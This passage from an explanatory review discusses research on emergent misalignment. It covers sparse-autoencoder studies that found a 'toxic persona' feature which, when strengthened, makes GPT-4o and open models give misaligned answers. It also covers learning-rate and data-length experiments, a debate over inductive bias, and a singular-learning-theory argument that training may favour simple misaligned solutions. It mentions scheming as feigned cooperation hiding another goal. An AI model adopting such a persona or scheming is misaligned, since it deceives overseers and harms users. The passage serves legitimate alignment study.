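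Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then added each of these features to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

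The most effective internal feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models much less misaligned. Changing the feature directly changed the behaviour, which is evidence that the models use the feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and other interventions brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. A search through one million web documents linked the features to stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The models may therefore have learned a general idea of a harmful character from their original training text, and narrow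 fine-tuning may then have made that idea more active.

Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower outcome by changing how the learning rate, the size of each training step, varied over time. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run fitted the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better aligned on other questions. A narrow solution may still be reachable, since they varied only the schedule and used one set of advice for this test.

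On two large sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the same model before any instruction training. The earlier models' internal responses to the questions predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. A model's earlier training therefore helps determine how broadly narrow fine-tuning affects its behaviour, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

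Other experiments suggest the effect is sensitive to details of the training data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misalignment also seemed to disappear after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. These results are a reason to check for such differences before concluding that a model's character has changed, though they do not show that length explains Wang and colleagues' finding.

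### Low-level preferences and high-level traits

Researchers disagree about whether "inductive bias" is a useful term for what decides these cases. In machine learning it usually refers to low-level preferences, such as a convolutional layer's equal treatment of all positions or a preference for small weights. Following a developer's intent and scheming (appearing to cooperate while secretly pursuing another goal) are much higher-level traits. Some researchers therefore avoid the term and study these traits directly, asking which ones a model already has, how well they persist through further training and when training on a narrow task changes behaviour more broadly.

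The opposing view is that high-level traits must come from the same training process as everything else. Under the general definition of inductive bias, a preference for a harmful character over a narrow habit counts as one. Langosco and colleagues use the term in this broad sense when they say that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on whether the biases of the model and the training algorithm favour a substitute goal.

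The broad definition is consistent, but it explains little on its own. After the CoinRun agent has run past the coin, anyone can say that it had a bias towards running right. A useful explanation would identify the bias beforehand and predict the result. This is possible for a convolutional layer's response to new positions, but none of these studies derives a trait such as following a developer's intent from low-level preferences.

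Partial predictions are possible without a complete theory of how gradient descent chooses weights. Zhang and colleagues used a model's earlier responses to predict some of the differences between questions. Wang and colleagues found a toxic-persona feature that sometimes signalled that a training procedure would cause misalignment before the model's answers showed it.

### When the simpler solution wins

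Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning, may link the two levels. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use it to argue that training can favour a simple, misaligned solution even when the intended solution fits the data better.

The argument concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to all possible settings of a network's weights and updates them as examples arrive. Let U be a region of settings around a simple solution u, and V a region around the intended solution v. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds of U against V is approximately

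log [p(U)/p(V)] ≈ (λᵥ − λᵤ) log n − (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ) n

Here ℓ is a solution's average error per example. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the solution's complexity, and is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The first term favours the simple solution and grows in proportion to log n, while the second favours the accurate solution and grows faster, in proportion to n.

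For example, suppose the complexities differ by 50 and the simple solution's error is higher by 1 on 1% of examples, so its average error is higher by 0.01. After 10,000 examples, the complexity term is about 460 and the error term is 100, so Bayesian inference strongly favours the simple solution. After 100,000 examples, the terms are about 576 and 1,000, so it favours the intended solution. The preference switches at about 54,500 examples. If the solutions differ on only one example in 10,000, it switches at about 7.9 million.

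This goes further than the usual meaning of inductive bias, because learning can favour the simple solution even when it fits the data less well. If the two solutions fit equally well, the second term vanishes and more examples of the same kind never favour the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think human values are especially vulnerable because they involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions. A much simpler rule of thumb could satisfy almost all the training examples.

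The most direct objection is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small Transformers learned to solve regression problems. Training first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex, more accurate one, much as the formula predicts. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training problems, so a preference for simplicity can also help the designer.

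The formula is also an approximation for large n, while the argument depends on what happens before n is large enough. The argument also assumes that the intended solution is the more complex one. That may not be true of a language model that has already learned a lot about what people want, because it might need only a small change to follow a developer's intent. The persona experiments suggest that what a model already represents affects which changes are easy, for both good and bad behaviour.

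Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how data shapes a network's internal structure. One objection they consider is that trial and error has worked well so far and may continue to. They reply that engineers could build early steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. Another objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. They accept that the necessary understanding may be out of reach, but point to the interpretable features that sparse autoencoders have found in large language models. Neither reply shows that singular learning theory is the right theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer their argument as a proof of concept, and do not measure λ for an aligned and a misaligned solution in a real language model.
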